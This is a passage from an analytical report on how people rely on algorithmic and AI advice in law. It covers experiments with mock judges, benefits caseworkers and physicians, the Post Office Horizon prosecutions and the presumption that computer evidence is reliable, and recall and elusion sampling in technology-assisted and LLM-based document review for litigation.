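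Of the participants who judged the third defendant before seeing the wrong rating, 66% gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But after the first group saw the rating, their figure fell to 43%. The other group's figure at the same step was 34%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating. Participants could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt, and by subtraction 67 must have chosen medium. Many seem to have compromised between the witnesses' evidence and the rating. A court that counted only how often its judges accepted wrong scores would miss this kind of influence. In a bail hearing, a judge influenced in this way might release a defendant but add conditions that the evidence does not justify.

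The second experiment had 260 participants, nine defendants and clearer statements, and participants gave their own judgments of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings were wrong for three of the nine defendants. When the statements pointed to innocence and the rating to guilt, participants who judged first put guilt at 18 on average, while those who had already seen the rating put it at 28. When the statements pointed to guilt and the rating to innocence, those who judged first averaged 80 and the others 71. But the two groups did about equally badly when they confirmed or changed the ratings. About 31% of those who had judged first got all three wrongly rated defendants right, compared with about 30% of the others.

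Seeing wrong advice first therefore harmed people's own judgments more, but deciding first did not protect the final decision. Earlier experiments that Agudo and colleagues summarise found more benefit in deciding first. In one by Green and Chen, people predicting whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested were most accurate when they made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's estimate and another afterwards. In one by Buçinca and colleagues, people choosing which ingredient to replace in a meal followed wrong advice less often if they had first made their own choice, though some still followed it.

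Schoeffer and colleagues warn that deciding first can also anchor people to their initial answer, so that they reject right advice as well as wrong. In the worked example, the caseworker has 20 errors to repair and only 10 right answers to protect. If deciding first raised the resistance rate by 0.2 and lowered the repair rate by the same amount, the caseworker would keep two more right answers but repair four fewer errors.

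Agudo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a different procedure. The person would make the decision, the system would give a second opinion to catch possible errors, and another person or a committee would settle any disagreement. In the worked example, 30 cases in every 100 would go to this third party, and the 10 in which the person and the system were both wrong would go unnoticed. A court might still want its staff to record an answer before seeing the system's, because without that record it cannot calculate either rate.

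### Caseworkers and a chatbot of varying quality

For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for public benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme once known as food stamps. The researchers deliberately made the questions difficult, using records of common mistakes by government agencies. Two experts confirmed the correct answer to each question.

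A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without help and got 49% right, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
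| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the least accurate chatbots helped on average, mainly because the caseworkers found the questions hard. But the benefit levelled off, and caseworkers using chatbots that were almost always right still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

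Distrust is probably only part of the explanation. The caseworkers reported following roughly 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement with good chatbots did not differ significantly from their agreement with bad ones. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, so in Lee and See's terms, the caseworkers' trust had almost no resolution. Because they could not tell how accurate their chatbot was, they rejected too much advice from excellent chatbots and accepted too much from poor ones. Years of experience made little difference to accuracy.

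The researchers measured the harm from wrong suggestions using 35 questions that some caseworkers had seen with one. The control group answered 38% of these questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 73% with a correct suggestion and fell to about 19% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%, although this comparison included only four easy questions.

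The caseworkers did not first answer alone, so the experiment did not measure the two rates directly. One can estimate them roughly by assuming that right suggestions never led anyone into error and wrong ones never led anyone to the right answer. Right suggestions then prevented about 35 of every 62 errors, or 56%, and caseworkers who would have been right alone still answered correctly about half the time when given a wrong suggestion. These figures are close to the rates of 0.6 and 0.5 in the worked example.

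The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google, another chatbot or any other outside tool. At work, they could have opened a policy manual, so the experiment may overstate the damage wrong suggestions do. It may also understate the damage, because caseworkers normally have clients waiting. Over a third of the participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because they thought the failures reflected the demands on caseworkers' attention.

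### Lay people and legal advice

The mock judges and caseworkers had evidence or training they could use to check the system's advice, but people with a legal problem and no lawyer often have neither. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) asked lay people in the UK how willing they would be to act on answers to questions about traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT wrote half of the answers each person saw, and British lawyers wrote the rest.

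In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants were not told who had written each answer. They rated their willingness to act on ChatGPT's answers at 7.23 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.74 for the lawyers' answers. Among those who were told, the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 78 participants who were not told the source again preferred ChatGPT's answers, by 7.08 to 6.82. A third experiment tested whether 110 participants could tell ChatGPT's text from the lawyers'. They averaged 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

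The differences in willingness are small, but they came from the text itself, because people preferred ChatGPT's answers only when they did not know who had written them. One question concerned a man accused of breaking "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated this name and explained what the section prohibited. The lawyer presumed the questioner meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and pointed out a detail in the story that did not make sense. The lawyer's answer is more careful, but a reader who wants to know what to do may find it less reassuring.

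Schneiders and colleagues did not measure whether the advice was correct or whether anyone acted on it, so their results cannot show that people over-trusted ChatGPT. The results suggest, however, that readers without legal training should not treat their confidence in a legal text as evidence of its quality.

### Confidence labels and explanations

If people cannot tell when a system is wrong, the designer might label each answer with the system's confidence in it. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 184 people solving 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The system was right on half the puzzles.

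In eight puzzles the confidence label was well calibrated, with right advice labelled high confidence or wrong advice labelled low confidence. In seven it was miscalibrated, with these labels reversed, and in the other five it was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with calibrated labels, but by only 2 points with miscalibrated ones. Participants who had started with a wrong answer mostly rejected right advice when it was labelled low confidence. Those who had started with the right answer usually kept it when the advice was wrong, but they gave it up more often when the wrong advice was labelled high confidence.

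The 20-point gain is unsurprising, because a calibrated label in this experiment effectively told participants whether to accept the advice. It is more worrying that participants followed the labels even though, across the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the labels were misleading almost as often as they were helpful. A court that buys a tool with confidence labels would need evidence of how often answers with each label are right in the kind of cases it hears.

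Explanations are another common proposal, but the evidence for them is weaker than their popularity suggests. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which Schemmer and others found that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments. Even when accuracy improves, people may just be following more of the advice. In the worked example, a caseworker with rates of 0.6 and 0.5 would improve from 77 right answers to 80 if an explanation persuaded her to accept all the advice, but she would no longer catch any of the program's errors.

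*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a mild version of this. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants did not get better at rejecting wrong advice, which they overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The type of explanation may matter. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used the two rates to compare explanations that list the features behind a recommendation with explanations that include examples. Examples led to a higher repair rate than lists of features did, but to a lower resistance rate than no explanation did. The sizes of both effects are very uncertain, with plausible values from 0.3% to 32.9% for repair and from 1.0% to 24.6% for resistance. If the pattern is real, examples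 mostly made the advice more persuasive.

### Citations

A citation should be more useful than an explanation, because the reader can check the answer against a source the system did not write. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* with 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages it cited from clinical guidelines or a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the answer and then made a final choice.

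The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Their repair rate was 64.3% and their resistance rate 64.6%, so they did not accept all of the model's advice. But by the paper's counts, the model was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always following it.

The overall rates conceal a large difference between answers whose citations seemed to support them and answers whose citations did not.

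| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Initial errors corrected after right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Right answers kept after wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. When most of the physicians rating a question thought that at least one citation supported the answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they did not. In the cases with apparent support, physicians corrected 93 errors and gave up only 15 right answers. But reading the citations was also their main protection against the model's mistakes, and it failed when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues note that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question.

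The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random, and a physician already inclined to change her mind may have read a passage more generously. They asked physicians to judge how well a passage supported the answer separately from whether they believed the answer, but that is hard to do. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment that varied the citations and the correctness of the answers independently would settle the question.

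*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI system, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. These are only correlations, and people who already distrust a system have more reason to look at the evidence.

A lawyer faces a similar risk when a research tool cites a real judgment on the right subject that does not decide the point in dispute. Checking that the judgment exists would not reveal the problem. She would have to read the judgment with the question in mind, which takes much longer than reading a highlighted passage.

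### From experiments to professional judges

Few of these participants resembled judges, which is typical of the field. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers from 1992 to 2023 on matching people's trust to a system's capability. It found no field studies. Of the laboratory studies, 29 recruited students and eight recruited experts.

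Agudo and colleagues defend their use of lay people by citing earlier work in which lay people and professionals behaved alike. The results for caseworkers and physicians are better evidence that the problem extends to professionals, because both groups had relevant training and still gave up right answers after seeing wrong advice. It would be surprising if judges were immune, but the effect could be larger or smaller for them because their working conditions differ from those of the experiments.

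Judges usually hear from two sides, and a party harmed by a wrong recommendation has a strong incentive to challenge it. Judges also often have to give reasons for their decisions, which a higher court may reverse. These safeguards could raise the resistance rate, but only if the parties know about the recommendation and have time to challenge it. In a bail hearing that lasts a few minutes, the judge's position is closer to that of Agudo's participants.

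The advice in the experiments was also wrong unusually often, for a third of the mock defendants and half of the logic puzzles. A tool that a court had tested properly should be wrong less often. Parasuraman's work on complacency gives some reason to expect that people who use a consistently reliable tool for months will notice fewer of its errors, so people in a courtroom could follow mistaken advice more often than participants did in the laboratory.

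Measuring the two rates also requires someone to know the right answer. That is feasible when a clerk checks whether a document meets a fixed requirement, as in the review of default judgments discussed later. It is much harder in criminal sentencing, where informed people disagree about the right sentence. With bail, a court can find out whether a defendant would come back only if it releases them, so if a judge detains someone because of a score that was too high, the court's records will not show the mistake.

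Where right answers exist, a court could run the test itself. It could take old files whose answers experts have confirmed, including some that the tool is known to get wrong, and ask staff to decide each one before and after seeing the tool's answer. The main obstacle is that the test needs many files. Only 48 of the 736 decisions in the physicians' study involved a right first answer followed by wrong advice, so the resistance rate of 65% has a wide plausible range, from 51% to 78%. If one file in 20 combined a right first answer from staff with wrong advice from the tool, a court drawing files at random would need about 1,000 of them to get 50 such cases, and a pilot with 100 files would produce about five.

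## Computer records presumed reliable: the Post Office Horizon prosecutions

From 2000 to about 2015, English courts convicted people who ran post offices on the basis of computerised accounts that nobody in the courtroom could check. The accounts came from Horizon, a system that the state-owned Post Office introduced in 1999 and the technology company Fujitsu maintained. Horizon was ordinary accounting software with no AI in it, but the cases are relevant to AI in law because a rule of evidence required courts to presume that the software worked.

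### The presumption

Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party who wanted to use a computer-generated document in court to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made the document inaccurate.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. Parliament repealed it in 1999. The courts have since applied a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly at the time in question. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly. Only then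 must the prosecution prove that it was.

The Law Commission reasoned from simple machines such as breath-test devices, which Mason (2025) criticises in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, in Solicitors Journal, sets out the barrister Paul Marshall's argument that the Commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them by entering the wrong data. Police can check a breath-test device against a sample of known strength, but no similar test would have revealed a fault in Horizon that occurred only when, for example, a screen froze halfway through a transfer.

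The Post Office had supported the repeal in its response to the Law Commission, according to Solicitors Journal. But section 69 was a weaker safeguard than its wording suggests. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a witness familiar with a computer could vouch for it without being an expert. The witness in that case was a store detective, and the computer was connected to the shop's tills.

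### From a shortfall to a conviction

Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered each sale and payment into Horizon, which calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If they counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall.

A fault in Horizon could create a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 a sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, in Scotland, was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash at an outlying branch. The screen did not respond properly, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts now showed £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found 112 such duplicates over five years, according to the High Court (2019) judgment on Horizon's reliability. Staff had corrected most of them.

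When nobody found the error, a shortfall could lead to a conviction in five steps.

1. The sub-postmaster had to settle the accounts before starting a new trading period. From 2005, Horizon let her pay the shortfall immediately or accept it as a debt to settle later, but gave her no way to dispute it on screen.
2. If she rang the helpline, staff often told her that she had to pay. They told many callers that nobody else was having the problem.
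3. If she could not pay, she might declare that the missing cash was in the branch so that she could open the next day. This exposed her to a charge of false accounting.
4. The Post Office sent auditors, suspended her and had its own investigators interview her. They usually treated the shortfall as a real loss and asked her where the money had gone.
5. The Post Office's lawyers prosecuted her privately. They often charged theft and then dropped that charge if she admitted false accounting and repaid the money.

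Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, faced a shortfall of about £36,000. The Post Office's investigator reported finding no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with it. She pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid prison, and people in her village helped her repay the money.

In a case like hers, no jury considered the evidence from Horizon, but the presumption still affected the choice she faced before trial. A defendant who could not show a fault in Horizon had little chance of explaining the shortfall to a jury, so a guilty plea could look safer.

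### The records that defendants did not have

Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors and a separate record of each fault they investigated. Fujitsu also held detailed audit data for each branch. Sub-postmasters could print only limited reports, and often lost access even to those once they were suspended. The Post Office could request the audit data, but in many prosecutions it either did not obtain the data or did not give it to the defence.

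Defendants needed the error records to show that Horizon might have failed, but they needed a specific reason to doubt Horizon before they could persuade the Post Office or a judge that the records were relevant. Seema Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for more disclosure before her trial in 2010. The trial went ahead without it, and she was convicted of a theft that had not happened and sent to prison while pregnant.

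In the same year, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a fault that had affected about 60 branches. According to notes that the High Court later examined, publicity could affect court cases and give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years. A sub-postmaster had therefore not necessarily made every entry recorded under her name.

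In 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, had known about faults in Horizon and failed to disclose them when he gave evidence for the prosecution. Clarke believed this had put the Post Office in breach of its duties as a prosecutor. The defendants who later appealed did not see his advice until 2020.

### The judgments, the 2024 Act and the inquiry

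The records came out mainly because 555 claimants sued together in *Bates v Post Office*. The Post Office resisted disclosing even the log of known errors, which its solicitors called a red herring. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's faults could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. Both sides' experts agreed there was strong evidence of 12 to 29 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. In an appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), the judge, Peter Fraser, goes through them and gives the years in which they occurred. He held that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that its successor was somewhat better but still had many faults.

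In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it in *Hamilton v Post Office*, including Jo Hamilton's. Those 39 prosecutions had depended on Horizon's reliability, with no independent proof of a loss. The court held that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or disclose what it knew, and had in effect made defendants prove that no loss had occurred. These failures made the trials unfair and were so serious that the prosecutions should never have gone ahead.

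Appeals were slow, so Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions itself through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. The Act covers theft, fraud, false accounting and related offences in branches that were using Horizon. It excludes convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld. Ministers recognised that the Act would probably clear some guilty people, but accepted this because examining every case would have taken too long.

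Counts of the convictions vary. Solicitors Journal gives more than 700, a figure usually used for the Post Office's own prosecutions, while Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports over 900 prosecutions. In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams put the number of people convicted at about 1,000. It found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of false shortfalls, and estimated that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

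The 2024 Act does not cover convictions based on Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office was opposing appeals over Capture in mid-2026. Its chairman said other evidence might support the convictions and that it was unclear how far the prosecutions had relied on the software. The board that advises on compensation replied that the Post Office had a blatant conflict of interest.

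### Trust without a record of performance

Purpose was nearly the only one of Lee and See's three bases of trust available to judges and juries. A national institution had bought Horizon to keep its accounts, and the institution's staff and an engineer from the supplier said that the system worked. Nobody gave the courts a measured rate of false shortfalls. The evidence that could have corrected their trust, such as the error log and other branches' complaints, stayed with the Post Office and Fujitsu.

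Sub-postmasters had more direct experience of Horizon, but the helpline made it harder for them to learn from that experience. A sub-postmaster who was told that no other branch had had the problem would reasonably suspect her own arithmetic. If staff had told her that dozens of branches had reported the same problem, she would have had a reason to distrust the software and something to tell her lawyer.

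Even if Horizon had been reliable in general, that would not have settled whether a particular shortfall was real. Suppose that 11,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a large false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It would be right 99.99% of the time and still produce about 13 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 20 a year, roughly four in ten large shortfalls are false. A jury that heard only that the system was 99.99% reliable would badly overestimate the chance that the defendant was a thief.

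The Post Office's expert in *Bates* relied on a similar average. He argued that bugs had affected so few of the many monthly accounts that a bug was very unlikely to explain any particular claimant's shortfall. Fraser rejected the analysis. The claimants were not a random sample of branches, because they had joined the case after suffering shortfalls they could not explain.

Theories of over-trust explain the behaviour of the jurors, and perhaps of investigators who sincerely believed in Horizon, but not of the people who knew about the faults and kept quiet. Training judges to be more sceptical of computers would have helped only if they had then ordered the Post Office to hand over the records.

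### Keeping or replacing the presumption

The best argument for the presumption is that it saves time. Thimbleby's *Law reform driven by understanding computers* criticises the rule but accepts that it speeds up litigation by avoiding technical examination of computers. Modern prosecutions can involve thousands of digital documents, and if the prosecution had to prove that every device worked, trials would take longer even when nobody doubted the evidence.

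The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* also blames the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and notes that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. This argument has some merit. After *Shephard*, the Post Office could probably have satisfied section 69 by calling an engineer to say that Horizon was working. But an engineer would have had to say so on oath in every contested case, and the defence could have asked what faults the engineer knew about.

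In the House of Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back section 69. She withdrew it on 11 February 2026 after a debate (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The ministry had already pointed out that the old section could now cover text messages and social media posts. Her redrafted amendment, recorded in Hansard for 10 March, would instead have abolished the presumption and required rules of court to give parties a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, would place the burden of proving reliability on prosecutors and software developers.

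Marshall and several computing experts had proposed a cheaper approach in 2020, after a justice minister asked him for recommendations. The party relying on the computer would first disclose its known errors, audits and records of changes. It would have to prove that the system was reliable only if those documents, or other evidence, gave reason for doubt. Defendants would therefore receive the error log without first having to prove an error, the requirement that had trapped the sub-postmasters. Disclosure would cost little for a well-maintained system, because its supplier should already keep such records. A dishonest party could still withhold them, but could less easily claim that nobody had asked for them.

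The ministry suggests limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection. It would exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, which it says includes breathalyser readouts and reports of data extracted from mobile phones. The distinction is hard to defend in those two examples, because a breathalyser calculates its reading and extraction software has to decode a phone's data before anyone can read it.

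The ministry's call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses, but its page still showed none on 9 September 2026. The page now describes the document as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", so any decision falls to that government's successor. In the March debate, Lord Keen complained that ministers had already had long enough, according to Hansard. Lord Beamish said a plan to use the Criminal Procedure Rules would leave in place the "absurdity" of presuming computer evidence reliable. The presumption appears to remain in force.

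### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American rule-makers have been considering whether to hold some machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert witnesses. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a human expert's testimony must help the court, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Proposed Rule 707, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would apply the same four requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, if a person giving the same evidence would have to meet them. It would exempt "basic scientific instruments".

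The proposal drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, would include a computer printout. The advisory committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June the committee above it sent the rule back for revision and further study. LexVisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) reports that the advisory committee planned to discuss the rule with technical experts and practitioners on 15 October 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect.

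Rule 707 would probably not have applied to Horizon's accounts even if it had been in force in England. A branch balance is a sum of recorded transactions, and a witness who read it out would not normally be giving an expert opinion. An existing American rule, 901(b)(9), is closer to section 69. It lets a party authenticate output with evidence that the process or system behind it produces an accurate result. A memo discussed in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* criticises this wording for confusing whether evidence is authentic with whether it is reliable. A Horizon printout could be an authentic copy of a branch's accounts and still show a loss that had never occurred.

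## Software that sorts documents for litigation

Lawyers who use software to sort documents can estimate its error rate in each lawsuit, whereas courts in the Horizon cases never learned how often the Horizon software created a false shortfall. Since 2012, courts have been deciding how much of the evidence about the sorting software's error rate the other side may see.

In civil litigation, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents. American courts call this stage discovery, and English courts call it disclosure. A large company may have millions of emails to search, and its lawyers traditionally searched by keyword or read everything. Technology-assisted review lets them read a small part of the collection while software sorts the rest, usually in four steps.

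1. Lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The software learns from the labels and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
3. Lawyers label the highest-ranked documents, and the software uses those labels to improve its ranking.
4. When few relevant documents are turning up, the lawyers stop and read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones they have missed.

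Lawyers need the last step because people are poor judges of their own searches. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which skilled paralegals searched by keyword until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, when on average they had found 20%.

### Recall and precision

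Recall is the share of relevant documents that a review finds. Precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant.

Suppose the software selects 20,000 of 100,000 documents, and lawyers read those and find 9,000 relevant ones. Precision is 45%. The lawyers then read a random sample of 2,000 from the 80,000 discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones. That is 0.5% of the sample, which implies that the software missed about 400. Recall is therefore about 9,000 out of 9,400, or 96%.

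This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only ten documents. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 190 to about 730 missed documents, so recall could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 98%. The calculation also assumes that the lawyers labelled every document correctly.

The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, 0.5% here. If relevant documents are rare, the elusion rate can be low even when recall is poor. For example, if 2% of the documents in a collection are relevant, software that discarded everything would have an elusion rate of 2% and a recall of zero.

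Sampling the discards also helps with errors of omission, which none of Skitka's remedies reduced. A lawyer checking a document review for omissions reads a limited pile at a definite time, so she does not have to watch constantly.

### The comparison with reading everything

In 2011 many lawyers still thought reading every document was the safest method. Grossman, a lawyer, and Cormack, a computer scientist, tested this belief with data from a 2009 exercise hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents requested in a mock lawsuit. Law students or professional reviewers labelled a sample of the documents. The teams could appeal these labels to a senior lawyer, who made the final decision.

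Grossman and Cormack used the final labels to score two of the teams and to estimate how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

| Subject of the request | Recall: team / reviewers | Precision: team / reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity transactions | 78% / 76% | 91% / 5% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 67% / 80% | 88% / 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% / 25% | 69% / 13% |
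| Destruction or retention of documents | 76% / 37% | 84% / 26% |
| Football and gambling | 76% / 79% | 91% / 89% |
| Average | 77% / 59% | 85% / 32% |

The teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average. Their advantage in average precision is far too large to be chance, but the difference in average recall is not statistically significant.

The reviewers' misses were mostly clear mistakes. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests, and judged that the relevance of only 4% was debatable. One reviewer had rejected an email whose sender planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m., although the request concerned the destruction of documents.

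The study has weaknesses, most of which Grossman and Cormack acknowledge. They chose two of the eleven teams, knowing that these had done best, and Cormack had worked on one of them. They adjusted their significance tests for this selection, but that cannot show how an average team would have done. A label could change only if a team appealed against it, though Grossman and Cormack argue that this favoured the reviewers, whose unchallenged errors counted as correct. Cormack's team also had a person read every document it handed over. The study therefore compares skilled searchers using software with hired readers, so a law firm that buys similar software cannot assume it will do as well.

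### What courts asked the parties to show

A court first approved the method in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex-discrimination case in New York involving about three million emails. The judge, Andrew Peck, cited the 2011 study. In *Selected Court Citations*, Grossman and Cormack quote his view that a review method should achieve higher recall and precision than the alternatives "at a cost proportionate to the 'value' of the case". The defendant agreed to show the plaintiffs the non-privileged documents it used to train the software, including irrelevant ones, and to check a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents.

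Ireland's High Court approved the method in 2015 in *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v Quinn*, provided that the process was sufficiently transparent. England's High Court followed in 2016 in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*, where the parties had agreed to use it on about three million documents. The English judge considered the cost of the alternatives and the value of the claim, and noted no evidence that the software would be less accurate than people. The trial was also far enough away for the parties to try something else if the software failed. None of the three decisions set a minimum recall.

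American courts soon treated the method as routine. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) notes that by 2015 Peck could call it "black letter law" that courts would permit a party to use the method. The paper adds that courts remained split over how much a party had to disclose about its process when the two sides had not agreed.

### Review by large language models

Newer tools use a large language model, which needs no training set. Lawyers describe what counts as relevant, and the model labels each document and generates an explanation. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California, LinkedIn used such a tool, Relativity aiR, to make the final relevance decisions on 204,444 documents, and people checked samples of those decisions. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the plaintiffs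 did not object to this use of the tool, but they asked for its elusion and error rates. Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request in June 2026 because the parties' agreement required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using such software, and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what it had produced.

Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) welcomed the decision, arguing that the validation process stays the same whichever "predictive engine" is used. The arithmetic of sampling is the same, but the plaintiffs could not see LinkedIn's results, and only LinkedIn had the documents needed to calculate an elusion rate. The sub-postmasters had been in a similar position over Horizon's error records. The LinkedIn plaintiffs did have other ways to look for gaps, such as comparing the documents they received with other sources.

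LinkedIn had also used 25 search strings to narrow the collection before the tool saw it. The plaintiffs objected that this would remove relevant documents, but Beeler allowed it because they had not shown that the strings were too narrow. Relevant documents removed this way can also lower recall. Suppose the 100,000 documents in the earlier example were what remained after keywords had removed another 400,000, and 0.5% of those were relevant. The lawyers would have missed a further 2,000 relevant documents, and recall would be 79% instead of 96%. A sample taken only from the software's discards would not reveal these missed documents.

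Other cases have involved more disclosure. Berman and colleagues report that two days after Beeler's decision, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had labelled irrelevant. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the parties in *James v. Cerebras* agreed to disclose their prompts and to test the discarded documents at 95% confidence with a 2% margin of error. This requires a sample of about 2,400 documents, about the same size as in *Da Silva Moore*. The parties also expected an elusion rate of no more than 3%. That limit could be too lenient, because in the Enron exercise fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to a typical request.

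In England, the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*. It accepted that the technology could supplement human review if rigorously checked, but doubted that language models could handle a case that complex.

Evidence that language models do better than older software is still thin. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that aiR had found 88% of the relevant documents in a collection of 45,004 about opioids, while a review using older software had found 64%. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. An expert had labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found only 73 relevant, so the plausible ranges were wide, at 78–94% for aiR and 52–75% for the older review.

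The comparison was also uneven. In the older review, a document counted as found only if contract lawyers agreed that it was relevant, and they rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. Nobody filtered aiR's selections this way. When Cormack and Grossman applied the lawyers' labels to both, the older review found 64% of the relevant documents and aiR found 59.5%. Without the lawyers' filter, the older software found 97% and aiR 88%. Part of the 97% is due to the size of the older review, which covered 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. A random selection of that size would have found about 76%.

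Cormack and Grossman also report that their own method, trained on 2,000 of the lawyers' labels, performed about as well as aiR. They have an interest in that result, and it comes from a single case. The effect of the contract lawyers is harder to dismiss. Giving them the final say over aiR's selections would have lowered its recall, as judged by the expert, from 88% to 59.5%.

### Why lawyers could measure reliability here

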